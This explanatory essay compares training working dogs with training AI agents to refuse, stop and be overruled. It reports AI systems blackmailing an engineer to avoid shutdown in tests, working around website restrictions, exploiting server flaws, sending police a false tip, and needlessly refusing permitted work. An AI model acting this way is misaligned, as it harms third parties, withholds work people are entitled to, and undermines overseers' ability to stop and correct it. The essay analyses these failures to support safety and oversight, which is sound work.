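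Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated this at Anthropic after its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests. In one test, an AI agent learns that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair, and it has the chance to blackmail him. Other tests give the agent a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The tests measure restraint more than refusal, because the agent has a harmful way to reach its goal but no direct order to do harm. They are still relevant to whether training in good conduct carries over to new situations.

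To fix this, the researchers first generated thousands of dilemmas similar to those in the test, kept only the responses in which the model did nothing wrong, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. They then tried responses that also explained the ethical reasons for the choice. Finally, they tried conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the model only gives advice. The amounts of training text are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

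| Training text | Amount | Harmful choices in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action with reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action with reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users on ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The drop from 15% to 3% is the best evidence that reasons matter, because the model did the right thing in every example in both sets. Training on the advice then matched the best result from the dilemmas with one twenty-eighth as much text, even though the advice looked much less like the test. It also helped more outside the test, and the model trained on advice did best in an audit of overall misbehavior. Training on the similar dilemmas improved the test scores but did not reduce misbehavior in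 separate automated audits.

Kutasov and colleagues point out that training on copies of the test is risky for this reason. The score improves but the underlying problem remains, and the developer can no longer use the test to detect it. A guide dog school would be in the same position if it trained and tested its dogs with the same white van.

It is less clear that the model learned to act on the reasons. The best advice came from having Claude rewrite each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Without that rewriting, harmful choices rose to 19%. The rewriting may have improved the responses in several ways at once, and the researchers say they do not fully understand why some of their methods work. They also ran most of the experiments on small and mid-sized models from one company.

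A dog trainer would recognize Anthropic's explanation of the original failure. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. This training did not cover acting as an agent, and Anthropic's researchers think the model fell back on patterns from its earlier training text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. Adding variety to the safety training reduced the problem. Adding tools to old training conversations helped a little, even though the tools were useless for the task. In one experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of AIs behaving well cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

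Anthropic's researchers regard the problem as unsolved. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, which showed that some lessons generalize more widely than others, but it is a reason not to assume that a model will follow a rule everywhere because it can explain it. Lindsey also reports that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A model's stated reason for refusing is therefore weaker evidence of why it refused than it may appear, although researchers can examine a model's internal activity, which a guide dog instructor cannot do with a dog.

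### Counting needless refusals

Developers have much better data on needless refusals than guide dog schools do, because they can put the same thousands of requests to every model, but the results depend heavily on which requests they choose.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, describes a test using harmless requests on sensitive subjects in seven languages. Fable 5.1 refused none of them when it ran without standing instructions, and 0.34% when it ran in Anthropic's chat product, whose instructions include safety guidance. On a matching set of harmful requests, the share of responses that gave no harmful help rose from 94.67% without the instructions to 99.53% with them. That share therefore rose by about 14 percentage points for each percentage-point increase in needless refusals. If one sensitive request in a hundred is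 harmful, the instructions prevent more damage than they cause when helping with a harmful request is more than about seven times as damaging as refusing a harmless one.

These rates describe the model alone. Anthropic runs separate filters that block some requests about topics such as hacking, and it says the filters will continue to block some harmless requests. A user who wants to know how often the product will refuse a request needs a rate that combines the model's refusals with the filters' blocks.

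The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that Beam refused 2.3% of 100,000 requests that people had sent to chatbots, while two other models that anyone can download refused 2.7% and 4.3%. Some of the requests may have been harmful, so these figures are upper limits on needless refusal. They also cannot be used to rank the models against Claude, which was tested on different questions.

Needlessly refusing even a few percent of steps can make an agent much less useful. A chatbot user can rephrase a refused question, but a refusal partway through an automated job may end the job. If an agent needlessly refused 2% of steps, and the refusals were independent, it would get through a 30-step job without a needless refusal only about 55% of the time.

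Results can be much worse in specialist work. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 requests about protein design, in matched sets of three. Each set posed the same task for different proteins, such as a human protein, one from the tuberculosis bacterium and a bacterial toxin. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for one model to 94.6% for another.

A high refusal rate did not mean good judgment. Weidener and colleagues measured how well each model separated the risk levels with Youden's J, which is the share of risky cases flagged minus the share of safe cases flagged. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, but ranked only seventh in refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the riskiest requests.

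The measure also has a weakness, because it grades risk by the protein rather than the purpose of the request. A scientist who asks for a molecule that binds to a toxin may be working on an antidote. A model could score high by accurately recognizing the names of dangerous proteins, with little ability to tell whether a request is dangerous.

Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of the outright refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, which they took as evidence of a few fixed templates rather than reasoning about each case. They attribute this more to the service they used to reach the models than to the models themselves. An earlier test, XSTest, had shown that models refuse plainly safe requests whose wording resembles something unsafe, much as a dog might refuse to pass a parked car because it had learned to stop for any car.

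A developer who looks only at dangerous cases can easily mistake more caution for better judgment. In tests of its coding agent, Anthropic found in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests about hacking much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

### Which training steps carry over

The first practice worth copying is to establish competence before judging refusal. An agent that stops because it cannot find a file is not showing caution, and neither is a puppy that stops because it is confused. Weidener and colleagues cite a distinction between "cannot" refusals, which reflect a limit on ability, and "should not" refusals, which reflect a policy. A developer can tell them apart by first checking that the agent completes the safe version of a task. The order of lessons matters less for models than for animals, because the documents about Claude's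 constitution worked even though the model was trained on them before it learned to hold conversations.

Staged hazards also work well for training AI agents, and they are much cheaper to create in software. A developer can give an agent a copy of a company's files and tell it to delete the only backup, then give it the same command when a second backup exists. The agent should refuse the first time and comply the second. The experiments with Claude suggest that hundreds of near copies of this scene would teach the agent mainly about backups, so the hazards need to vary. The developer should also reserve some kinds of hazard for testing.

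Humphrey's rule carries over only in part. An agent that deletes the wrong folder does not stumble as a result, so the mistake has no effect on it unless someone lowers its score. The part about hints applies directly. If the training environment quietly blocks every dangerous deletion and records the job as a success, it does the agent's checking for it, and the agent learns that deleting things is fine. The developer should let the deletion go through in the training copy and count it as a failure.

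A natural next step is to include deliberately bad commands in training, since users will give bad ones. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorization it could not verify somewhat more readily than an earlier model, Opus 5. Trainers could test the same weakness with a simulated user who insists that a backup exists when the records show none. CNIB's warning about confusion matters even more for agents. A dog that overrides a pull on the harness continues along the sidewalk, but an agent rewarded for overriding its user might learn to dismiss valid corrections. The exercises should therefore include plenty of valid corrections and reward the agent for declining and explaining, not for carrying out its own plan.

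All of this training makes refusal more likely, so a developer also has to score needless refusals as errors. The schools' public descriptions do not mention a specific penalty for them, but a dog that kept refusing could not complete the walking route that Guide Dogs for the Blind uses as a preliminary test. An agent needs a similar test made up of ordinary jobs that look slightly alarming but are safe to finish. The penalty for abandoning a job should reflect how much the delay would harm the user, so it should be higher for an agent that updates payroll records than for one that drafts emails.

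## Stopping, recalling and overruling the animal or the agent

Refusing to start something and refusing to stop it are both disobedience, but they need opposite rules. Schools train guide dogs to refuse to cross a road when a car is coming, but a dog that refuses to go forward must still come when its handler calls. A patrol dog that refuses to stop keeps biting a person after its handler orders it to let go.

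If a dog wrongly refuses to start, the handler can usually wait and try again with nothing lost, but if it wrongly refuses to stop, the harm continues and the handler has lost the means of ending it. A handler who can reliably stop a dog can let it decide more, because its other mistakes will do less damage.

### Recall and release

The International Guide Dog Federation requires a guide dog to return when called and make physical contact with its handler, both when it is running free and in social settings. The contact is probably required because a blind handler cannot see whether the dog has come back, or where it is when she needs to clip on its leash. A user who tells an AI agent to stop similarly needs confirmation, such as an independent log showing that it has stopped acting, because the agent's own message could be wrong.

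Schools make recall easier by choosing suitable dogs. The federation requires guide dogs to have a low chase instinct and to return to work readily after a distraction. It also bans shock collars, prong collars and all-chain collars, so schools cannot use them to bring back an unwilling dog.

Police forces and armies want patrol dogs that are keen to chase and bite, so the dogs that most need a reliable recall are among the least inclined to come back. Under US Air Force rules, a patrol dog holds on until it hears "out". Trainers commonly teach this with a helper in a padded sleeve, who goes still at the command and then lets the dog bite again as a reward for letting go. If "out" always ended the game, the dog would have a reason to hold on. To teach recall, the trainer calls the dog back partway through a chase, at first on a long line. Many practice chases still have to end in a bite,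 or the dog may start to slow down because it expects the call.

An AI agent has a reason to avoid interruption if its developers score every interrupted job as a failure, but it may learn to get itself stopped if they reward it generously for stopping. The simplest way to avoid both problems is probably to leave interrupted jobs out of the score and penalize only actions taken after the order to stop.

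There seem to be few published figures on how often working patrol dogs fail to let go on command, and a short test can't measure this reliably. A dog that ignores one release command in ten will pass a single trial 90% of the time and three trials in a row 73% of the time. The trial is also easier than real work because the dog may know the field and the helper, and the helper isn't panicking. A police force could get better figures by recording how many commands each real release took. Those records would also be useful evidence if the person bitten sued.

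### After a refusal

When a guide dog refuses a command, it usually stands still until the danger has passed, though it may back up or lead the handler clear. The handler then has to find out what is wrong. The Israel Guide Dog Center teaches handlers to pause and feel what the dog's body is doing rather than insist. One of its graduates, Eitan, heard a pedestrian signal beep in Tel Aviv and told his dog, Luna, to go forward. She did not move. He repeated the command and she backed up slightly. Moments later, a motorcycle ran the red light.

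Eitan and Luna's story illustrates well what a second command can do. Repeating the command did not override Luna, but it let Eitan check her judgment of the road a second time. The story comes from a charity that asks for donations on the same page, which is unlikely to print one about a dog that stopped for no reason.

The strength of a second refusal as evidence of danger depends on what causes the dog's mistaken refusals. In the earlier invented example, the chance of real danger after one refusal is about 15%. If the dog's mistakes are momentary and unrelated, a second refusal raises it to about 77%. But if the dog is afraid of a flapping banner that is still there, it will refuse again whether or not a car is coming, so the second refusal adds little evidence.

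The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that declines a task. If the refusal was a mistake, asking again in the same words will often produce the same mistake, so a second refusal is weak evidence that the first was right. The user would learn more by asking what the agent found and checking that directly.

The best way to investigate also depends on the hazard. A car will move on, so the handler only has to wait. The Israel Guide Dog Center also describes a dog that refuses to board a bus because of a wide gap at the door. Waiting would not help there, but the handler could feel for the gap with her foot. If she finds nothing, she can try again, ask a passerby or choose another route.

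A handler determined to overrule her guide dog can repeat the command, perhaps with "hop up", the usual way to urge on a stalled dog. Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge*, note that guide dogs learn to ignore "hop up" when obeying would be dangerous. Her other option is to let go of the harness and walk, which the dog isn't trained to prevent.

Mirsky and Stone propose a guide robot that makes the final decision in specific hazardous situations and uses a reasonable amount of force to stop the handler. The power to restrain a handler is much greater than a guide dog's power to refuse to lead her. She can still cross the street with a cane or a stranger's help if her dog refuses wrongly, but not while a robot is wrongly holding her back.

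According to *R-HTN*, later work by Mirsky and colleagues proposes that users should be able to override a machine's disobedience. The rule for guide dogs is stricter, since the dog must not move into a car's path however often the handler asks. This makes sense because the handler's insistence adds no new information about the traffic. But an AI agent's user may know something relevant that the agent doesn't, such as that a colleague backed up the files yesterday. She should therefore be able to override the agent once she has seen its reason for refusing, at least when the harm would fall mainly on her. When it would fall on customers or strangers, somebody else should have to agree.

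### The five steps at the office

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version of the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who asks for help cleaning up a desktop and a model that deletes all the files. Most people would recognize that as a mistake. In a harder case, a manager whose disk is full tells an agent to delete a folder called "old exports", which holds the only backup of the customer database.

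Mirsky and Stone divide intelligent disobedience into five steps, which they illustrate with a guide robot at a crossing. The parallel office example in the last column is invented.

| Step | Guide robot | Office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Global objectives: the standing goals | Keep the handler safe | Do not destroy data the company cannot recover |
| Local objectives: what the person wants now | Reach her destination | Free up disk space |
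| Plan recognition: how she means to get it | Use this crossing | Delete this folder, which she thinks is not needed |
| Consistency check: whether the plan conflicts with the goals | A car is coming | No other backup exists |
| Mediation: what to do about the conflict | Wait, or lead her to another crossing | Explain the problem and ask, or suggest other files to delete |

The consistency check takes more work than any other step in the office. The robot only has to notice a car, but the agent can't tell from the folder's name that it is the last backup. The agent has to open the folder, recognize the contents and search other drives for copies. It may lack permission to look at some of those drives, in which case it should report only that it found no other copy.

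If a plan merely fails to achieve what the person wants, Mirsky and Stone would have the robot ask for clarification or explain the inconsistency before it disobeys. If the plan conflicts with a strict standing goal, the robot must not carry it out. They suggest measuring how quickly a robot catches conflicts and how many it resolves without disobeying. These are good measures for office agents, which can ask a question far more easily than a dog can. Evaluators should also count needless questions, since an agent could otherwise score well by asking about everything.

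An agent may not need all five steps to refuse. Mirsky and Stone exclude simple safety limits, such as a wheelchair that will not hit a wall, from intelligent disobedience because they involve no reasoning about the person's goal. By that standard, a guide dog's refusal at the curb may not qualify as intelligent disobedience either. The office agent could likewise follow a fixed rule never to delete the last copy of anything without confirmation, which does not require the second and third steps.

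Inferring the manager's plan is more useful for deciding what to say to her. The agent can point out her likely false belief and suggest another way to free up space. The inference also helps in the opposite case, when she means to destroy the last copy because a customer has asked the company to erase his data. It is safest for the fixed rule to trigger the pause and for the agent to use the inferred plan only to word its question. If the agent could skip the pause based on its inference, it would destroy the data when it wrongly guessed that she had another backup.

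The five steps also end too early. Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics*, compare them with a broader account of "rebel agents", AI agents that may reject or oppose what people ask of them. That account has separate stages for carrying out the rebellion and for what follows it, which the five steps hardly cover. Mirsky and Stone add that a guide robot that takes a different route should do so in a way that it can explain and the handler can accept. If an office agent moved the backup to another drive without asking, it would avoid one harm but might cause another by putting customer data where unauthorized staff could read it. The agent should therefore suggest the move rather than make it.

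### Going around a hazard or around a rule

*R-HTN* tested whether agents do better by going around a forbidden step than by stopping at it. The main experiment sent five simulated drones to assigned places on a 400-square grid with ten hazard zones. In most versions, some of the zones moved at random. Each drone started with 38 energy points. An ordinary move used one point, but a move into, out of or within a hazard zone used 20. The experiment compared three kinds of drone over 100 runs at each setting.

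| Drone's response to a hazard zone | Goals reached, out of 5 | Violations per run |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 2 to 3 | 4 to 6 |
| Stops and waits for a new command | 2 to 2.5 | 0 |
| Finds a way around it | 4 to 4.5 | 0 |

The drones that went around did best, but the conditions favored them. The hazard zones always had gaps between them, so checking one move ahead was enough to find a way through. The obedient drones did poorly partly because two moves in a hazard zone would exceed a drone's whole allowance. The drones that stopped had nobody to answer them, so each stop meant giving up on a goal. With an attentive user, they would probably have reached more goals.

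The experiment also leaves out the main danger of replanning, that an agent may treat a rule itself as an obstacle to get around. Anthropic's October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. In most of them, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that some models exploited software flaws on outside servers, and some found ways to reach data available only for a fee.

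A drone that flies around a storm serves the purpose of the rule about storms, but an agent that gets paid data without paying defeats the purpose of the restriction, even if it follows its instructions literally. A practical test is whether the person who set the restriction would object to the new route. An agent that cannot tell should stop and report that it is stuck. Judging whether a detour is acceptable is harder for an agent than for a guide dog, because a dog leading its handler around roadworks has no reason to care who put up the barrier, while a barrier on a website is often somebody's decision about who may enter.

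The best-known case in Anthropic's report involved a different failure. Anthropic asked a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. The model submitted a message saying it remembered seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

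A ban on "destructive" submissions left the model to judge which ones were destructive, and it judged badly. A rule against submitting any form to a real organization would have been cruder but much easier to follow.

No one could have called the model back in time, because no one knew what it was doing. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) dates the tip to July 18 and Anthropic's discovery of it to September 28, 72 days later. Police found that the message had gone to spam and not been passed to investigators, but they called the delay unacceptable. A patrol dog's handler normally sees the bite as it happens, but an agent that sends one email a second can send 600 before a user who checks every ten minutes notices a problem. The power to stop the agent therefore helps little unless it works slowly or something else monitors it.

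Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behavior. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, also reports the cutoff. The cutoff works like a leash because it does not depend on the model's cooperation. But it rules out any test that needs the live web, and it does not protect customers whose agents use the web every day.

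### What AI companies ask of their models

AI companies' written rules now distinguish refusing a task from resisting being stopped. OpenAI's *Model Spec* of October 29, 2026 has a new section on human oversight. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, the model should remain correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, adds that the model should flag any disagreement with people's decisions. It may therefore object to a shutdown but not evade it.

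Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* of September 2026 also requires models to accept shutdown. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the code requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. This addresses the most common problem in Anthropic's report more directly than a shutdown rule does, because most of those models had met an obstacle and kept going without having received an order to stop.

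The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to decline a task as a conscientious objector, but not to express disagreement through deception, sabotage or resisting shutdown. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on rules of action. But the two companies want much the same behavior when an AI is told to stop, and it is closer to a patrol dog releasing its bite on the "out" command than to a guide dog refusing an unsafe command.

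OpenAI gives its models more room to question a task before starting it. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz reads the new text as telling the model to warn people about a bad choice but let them make it. A guide dog, by contrast, refuses to lead its handler into traffic. An office agent that followed the rule as Mowshowitz reads it would warn the manager about her backup, then delete it if she insisted.

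Under another provision, a model should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden action or performing it indirectly. The dog comparison would not reveal this gap, because a dog cannot send another dog to bite someone, whereas an agent can start other agents. An order to stop therefore has to reach all of them, or the helpers can carry on after the first agent halts.

Under the other provision, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task appears to be a test, unless someone explicitly says otherwise. Claude's false tip shows why this matters, since Anthropic was running a test but the police form was real. Mowshowitz objects that the rule should cover all effects, not just side effects. The tip supports his objection because sending it was the task the model had set itself, not a side effect.

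These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", so a deployer should test how an agent responds to a stop order before relying on it. The test should include stops at awkward moments, such as just before the agent finishes a long job, when a model trained to complete tasks may be most likely to carry on.

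### When stopping is unsafe

A rule that an agent must always stop when told assumes that stopping does little harm. This is only partly true for a patrol dog, since a suspect it releases may run or attack. The dog must let go anyway, because the handler has decided to take that risk and may have seen the suspect surrender. For a guide dog in the middle of a road, standing still can be as dangerous as moving. Mirsky and Stone likewise require a robot to predict how its intervention will affect the handler, and they note that a gradual drift off the sidewalk calls for a different response from a car that requires an emergency stop.

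Suppose an agent is paying 200 employees $3,000 each, and someone halts it after 120 payments, leaving 80 people unpaid. If a colleague restarts the job from the beginning, the first 120 are paid twice and the company overpays by $360,000. The worst moment to stop is after the agent sends a payment but before it records the bank's reply, because no one knows whether that payment went through. The usual remedy is to give each payment a unique reference, so that the bank can reject duplicates and the job can resume safely.

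If an agent migrating customer records moves them one at a time, deleting each from the old system after moving it, a halt splits the records between two systems, as in the earlier example. The agent could instead copy everything while the old system stays in use, check the copy, switch over and delete the old records weeks later. A halt during the copying then leaves the old system complete and working. This takes more storage, and someone has to carry over any changes made during the copying, but for most companies it is worth doing.

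Whether an agent can stop safely thus depends largely on how the job was set up. *R-HTN* similarly argues that agents that may be unable to turn back need to look several steps ahead before committing. A deployer could require the agent to state, before it starts, which steps it cannot interrupt and how long each will take. If the agent could not interrupt any step of a six-hour job, a person should redesign the job before approving it.

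An agent also needs a rule for a stop order that arrives at a bad moment. It could reasonably start nothing new, finish or undo the current small unit of work, and report what remains. In the payroll example, it would settle the payment in progress and leave the other 80 alone. This gives the agent a little discretion over when it stops, which it could abuse by repeatedly claiming to need more time. Mirsky warns that people could exploit a system's ability to disobey to get past its own safeguards, and an outsider might do so by persuading an agent that stopping would be harmful.

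The deployer should therefore set the time limit for stopping in advance, in seconds for a payment and perhaps minutes for a database, and should also have a way to cut off the agent's access without its cooperation. Cutting off access may leave a mess, and the agent should be able to warn the user about it. But the user must be able to go ahead anyway, because she may know something the agent does not, such as that the list of employees is fraudulent.

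## Keeping the handler's expectations out of the result

Whoever tests a working animal usually knows the right answer, and the animal may learn to read that person instead of doing the job. The best-known example is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to answer sums by tapping his hoof and stopping at the right number. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested him in various settings and found that he was reacting to slight, unintended movements by the questioner and the audience, such as jerks of the head. *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?* recounts that animal researchers have since taken precautions against this "Clever Hans effect".

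The people who cued Hans did so unknowingly, so their honesty didn't prevent it. Because following these cues worked whenever the questioner knew the answer, a thousand correct replies to such people were hardly better evidence that he could do arithmetic than ten. Asking him a few questions that nobody present could answer was a much better test.

Dogs are especially good at reading people. According to *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research*, dogs often follow a human cue even when it contradicts their own senses. A handler may walk faster past a place where she expects nothing and linger where she expects a find. Taking the dog off its leash removes some of these cues but not all. Ensminger and Papet (2011), in *Cueing and Probable Cause*, list others that Papet saw while training and testing detection teams, such as staring at a hiding place, tightening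 the leash and reaching for the reward too soon.

### Blindfolding the instructor

A guide dog instructor can see the curb the dog is supposed to find, so The Seeing Eye has its instructors wear a blindfold to walk with each dog halfway through training, and again on a more complicated route at the start of the fourth and last month. A training manager follows close behind to keep the pair safe and judge the dog's work. The second walk also helps the school decide which blind person should get the dog.

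The blindfold is a better safeguard than Humphrey's instruction to keep the head still, because an instructor can't give away what she doesn't know. But if she has walked the same street for weeks, she may remember where the curb is and slow down before it out of habit, so the best route for the test is one she has never walked.

Detection teams can't copy this directly, because the handler has to watch the dog to read its behavior. They can instead keep the handler from knowing where the target is, or whether there is one.

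### Red paper in a church

*Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer, 2011) tested what happens when handlers have a false belief about where the target is. The researchers recruited 18 certified police teams: 13 for drugs, three for explosives and two for both. According to UC Davis (2011), the researchers' university, the teams worked in a church that none of them had visited before. Each team searched four rooms twice, for five minutes at a time, for a total of 144 searches.

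The researchers told the handlers that each room might contain up to three targets and that red paper marked a target in two of the rooms. No room contained drugs or explosives, so every alert was false. Two rooms contained sausages and tennis balls as decoys to attract the dogs' interest. The trade site AviationPros gives the number of alerts at each marked or decoy location.

| Room | Alerts at the paper or decoy, out of a possible 36 |
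|---|---|
| No paper, no decoy | – |
| Red paper only | 32 |
| Decoy only | 17 |
| Red paper at a decoy | 30 |

Handlers called 225 alerts across 144 searches, and only 21 searches had none. One team apparently called no alerts in any of its eight searches, so the other 17 teams completed only 13 of their 136 searches without an alert.

Where the alerts occurred is strong evidence that handlers' beliefs affect the result. Red paper, which meant something only to the handlers, drew nearly twice as many alerts as food or a toy that the dogs could smell. Putting food or a toy beside the paper did not increase the number of alerts.

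The study is much weaker evidence about how many false alerts belief causes. About two-thirds of the alerts, 146 of 225, were at places with neither paper nor a decoy, and the average number of alerts did not differ between the four kinds of room. The paper in the rooms seems to have changed where handlers called alerts more than how often. All the handlers expected targets in every room, so the study had no comparison room that they believed was empty. Some of the alerts might therefore have happened whatever the handlers believed.

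### Did the handler cue the dog or misread it?

An observer who did not know what was in the room recorded each alert, but only the handler decided what counted as one. Nobody filmed the searches. A handler who believed the red paper marked a scent might have tensed up beside it and caused the dog to sit. Or the handler might have mistaken a sniff at the paper for an alert. The results fit either explanation, and Lit, a former detection dog handler, called for repeating the study on video.

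Ensminger and Papet describe two traffic stops in Nebraska. In one, a trooper reported an alert because his dog was sniffing more intensely, though it had not scratched at the car as it was trained to do. He admitted that perhaps only someone familiar with the dog would recognize the sign. The court excluded the evidence because it wanted a signal that others could observe. In the other, a defense expert noticed on the video that the handler raised his hand just before the dog sat.

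The two errors need different remedies. A second person who watches the dog without knowing the handler's suspicions can catch a misreading. But a dog responding to a cue may alert clearly, and the second person would agree that it had alerted. Preventing a cued alert requires that the handler not know the expected answer or that the dog learn to ignore the cue, as in Guthrie's training.

Ensminger and Papet's main criticism of the study is that the rooms may not have been free of drug and explosive odors. To make the deception convincing, an experimenter carried bagged marijuana and gunpowder into every room at the start of each day, and dogs can follow traces of odor. Lit and colleagues pointed out that no dog alerted by the doors where the containers had stood. Leftover odor could have caused some of the 225 alerts, but it is hard to see why it would have collected around the red paper.

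Handlers also objected to the deception. Cynthia Otto, who runs a working dog center at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that people felt "duped". Lit could not get handlers to cooperate in further research and called the study "a real career-ender". This probably helps explain why there has been so little direct replication.

Ensminger and Papet make a fairer objection that the experiment resembled a reliable tip that drugs are in a particular car, whereas most police searches begin with a weaker suspicion. But some officers do begin with a strong suspicion. Gunnar Fulmer, a police dog handler in Washington State, told NPR that his dog alerts in about 99% of deployments, "because we already know what's in the car".

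A dog's alert adds little evidence if the dog nearly always alerts when its handler is suspicious, even if the handler is usually right. Suppose 30% of the cars an officer suspects contain drugs. If his dog alerts to 90% of cars with drugs and 10% of those without, whatever he believes, an alert raises the chance of drugs to about 79%. If the dog alerts whenever he is suspicious, the chance stays at 30%, though he may feel much more confident.

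### Telling handlers how many targets there are

DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020) did not deceive the handlers in their study, *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*. They recruited 20 professional teams and 39 sport teams, which search for scented oils in competitions. Each team searched three areas, with one target in the first, one in the second and none in the third. The researchers told about half the handlers that there were exactly two targets and that one area was blank. They told the other handlers only that they would search three areas.

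In the blank area, 40% of the professional teams and 51% of the sport teams called at least one false alert. The difference in false alerts between the two groups was not statistically significant.

The lack of a difference is only a partial reply to Lit and colleagues, because the information doesn't seem to have changed what the handlers believed. In a survey afterwards, the two groups reported similar expectations of finding a target in the third area. One likely reason is that many teams had missed earlier targets, with the professionals missing 50% in the first area and 35% in the second. A handler who knew there were two targets and had found only one might reasonably expect the other to be in the third area.

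The groups were also small. With ten professional teams in each, even a true difference of 20% versus 60% would more often than not have missed statistical significance. According to K9 Nose Work Blog's *Is your K9 Nose Work dog working you* (2014), a 2012 study posted by Roger Abrantes concluded that dogs found targets independently of their handlers' beliefs, although false alerts rose somewhat when handlers expected a target. That rise may be real even if it was not statistically significant.

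DeChant and colleagues provide some evidence that expectation isn't the only cause of false alerts. Eight sport handlers had found both targets and knew there were only two, so they had good reason to think the last area was empty, but two of them still called an alert there. Sport teams' false alerts also came about 20 seconds later in a search than their correct ones. DeChant and colleagues suggest that a dog that has found nothing may try an alert in the hope of a reward.

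Knowing the number of targets did affect how sport teams searched. Handlers who did not know the number spent 69 seconds longer in the blank area, and their dogs looked back at them about three times as often. A longer search gives the dog more time to try an alert, so a handler's expectation might cause some false alerts just by prolonging the search.

The researchers also filmed the dogs, as Lit had recommended. When a professional team missed a target, its dog had sniffed there an average of 9.5 seconds longer than at a similar place nearby. In at least some of these cases, the dogs had apparently noticed something but either gave no clear alert or gave one their handlers didn't recognize.

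Lit and colleagues give better evidence that a specific false belief can move alerts to a particular place, but DeChant and colleagues' experiment is more useful for judging how far to trust an alert when nobody has misled the handler. The professional teams in that experiment found about 58% of the targets. At the same rates, if they searched 100 rooms, ten of which contained a target, they would find about six targets and call false alerts in 36 empty rooms, so only about one in seven rooms with an alert would contain a target.

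### When the evaluator doesn't know either

In a single-blind test, the evaluator knows where the target is but the handler does not. In a double-blind test, neither of them knows. NIST's *Double-Blind Assessment*, a definition from a US standard for explosives dogs, adds that they must not know whether there is a target at all. The evaluator's knowledge matters because both the dog and the handler can pick up cues from her. For example, the handler may notice that she stops writing when the dog reaches the right suitcase.

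DeChant and colleagues compared the two kinds of test with 53 of their teams and found similar accuracy. But the same researcher ran both tests and always knew the answer. In the version they called double-blind, she just faced a wall. She was also trained to avoid giving cues, which most evaluators are not. DeChant and colleagues acknowledge that a less impartial judge might still give cues, and that even Pfungst had trouble suppressing his own cues to Clever Hans.

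Routine police tests show a much larger difference. Quigley-McBride and colleagues (2026) analyzed six years of annual narcotics tests, covering 667 first attempts by 133 teams (abstract in Behaviorist Book Club's *Strengthening operational performance in canine detection teams with double-blind certification testing*). In vehicle searches, 94% of teams passed single-blind tests and 72% passed double-blind tests. In luggage searches, the rates were 100% and 88%.

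Many teams that failed a double-blind test passed on their second attempt, which suggests that some had failed because the format was unfamiliar. Behaviorist Book Club, a website for behavior analysts, therefore goes too far in treating the drop in pass rates as proof that handlers had been picking up cues from the evaluators. Still, the double-blind pass rate is the better guide to how a team will perform at work, because nobody at a real search knows the right answer.

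A double-blind test also needs an unpredictable answer. Fred Helfers, a retired police dog handler who designs tests for a dog association in the Pacific Northwest, rolls dice to decide which cars or suitcases will contain drugs. Sometimes the dice produce several searches in a row with no drugs, and he told NPR that some new teams failed such a sequence. He thinks they kept circling the car until they saw something that wasn't there. A person choosing the hiding places would probably avoid long runs of blanks, and handlers would learn to expect a find after a few of them.

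The blank searches should contain distractions too. If only the targets had ever touched latex gloves, a dog could pass the test by smelling for gloves. In *Explosive detection canines in the field*, Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues (2025) put gloves, crayons and taco seasoning in the same kinds of containers as their explosives. Some of their searches contained only distractions and empty containers.

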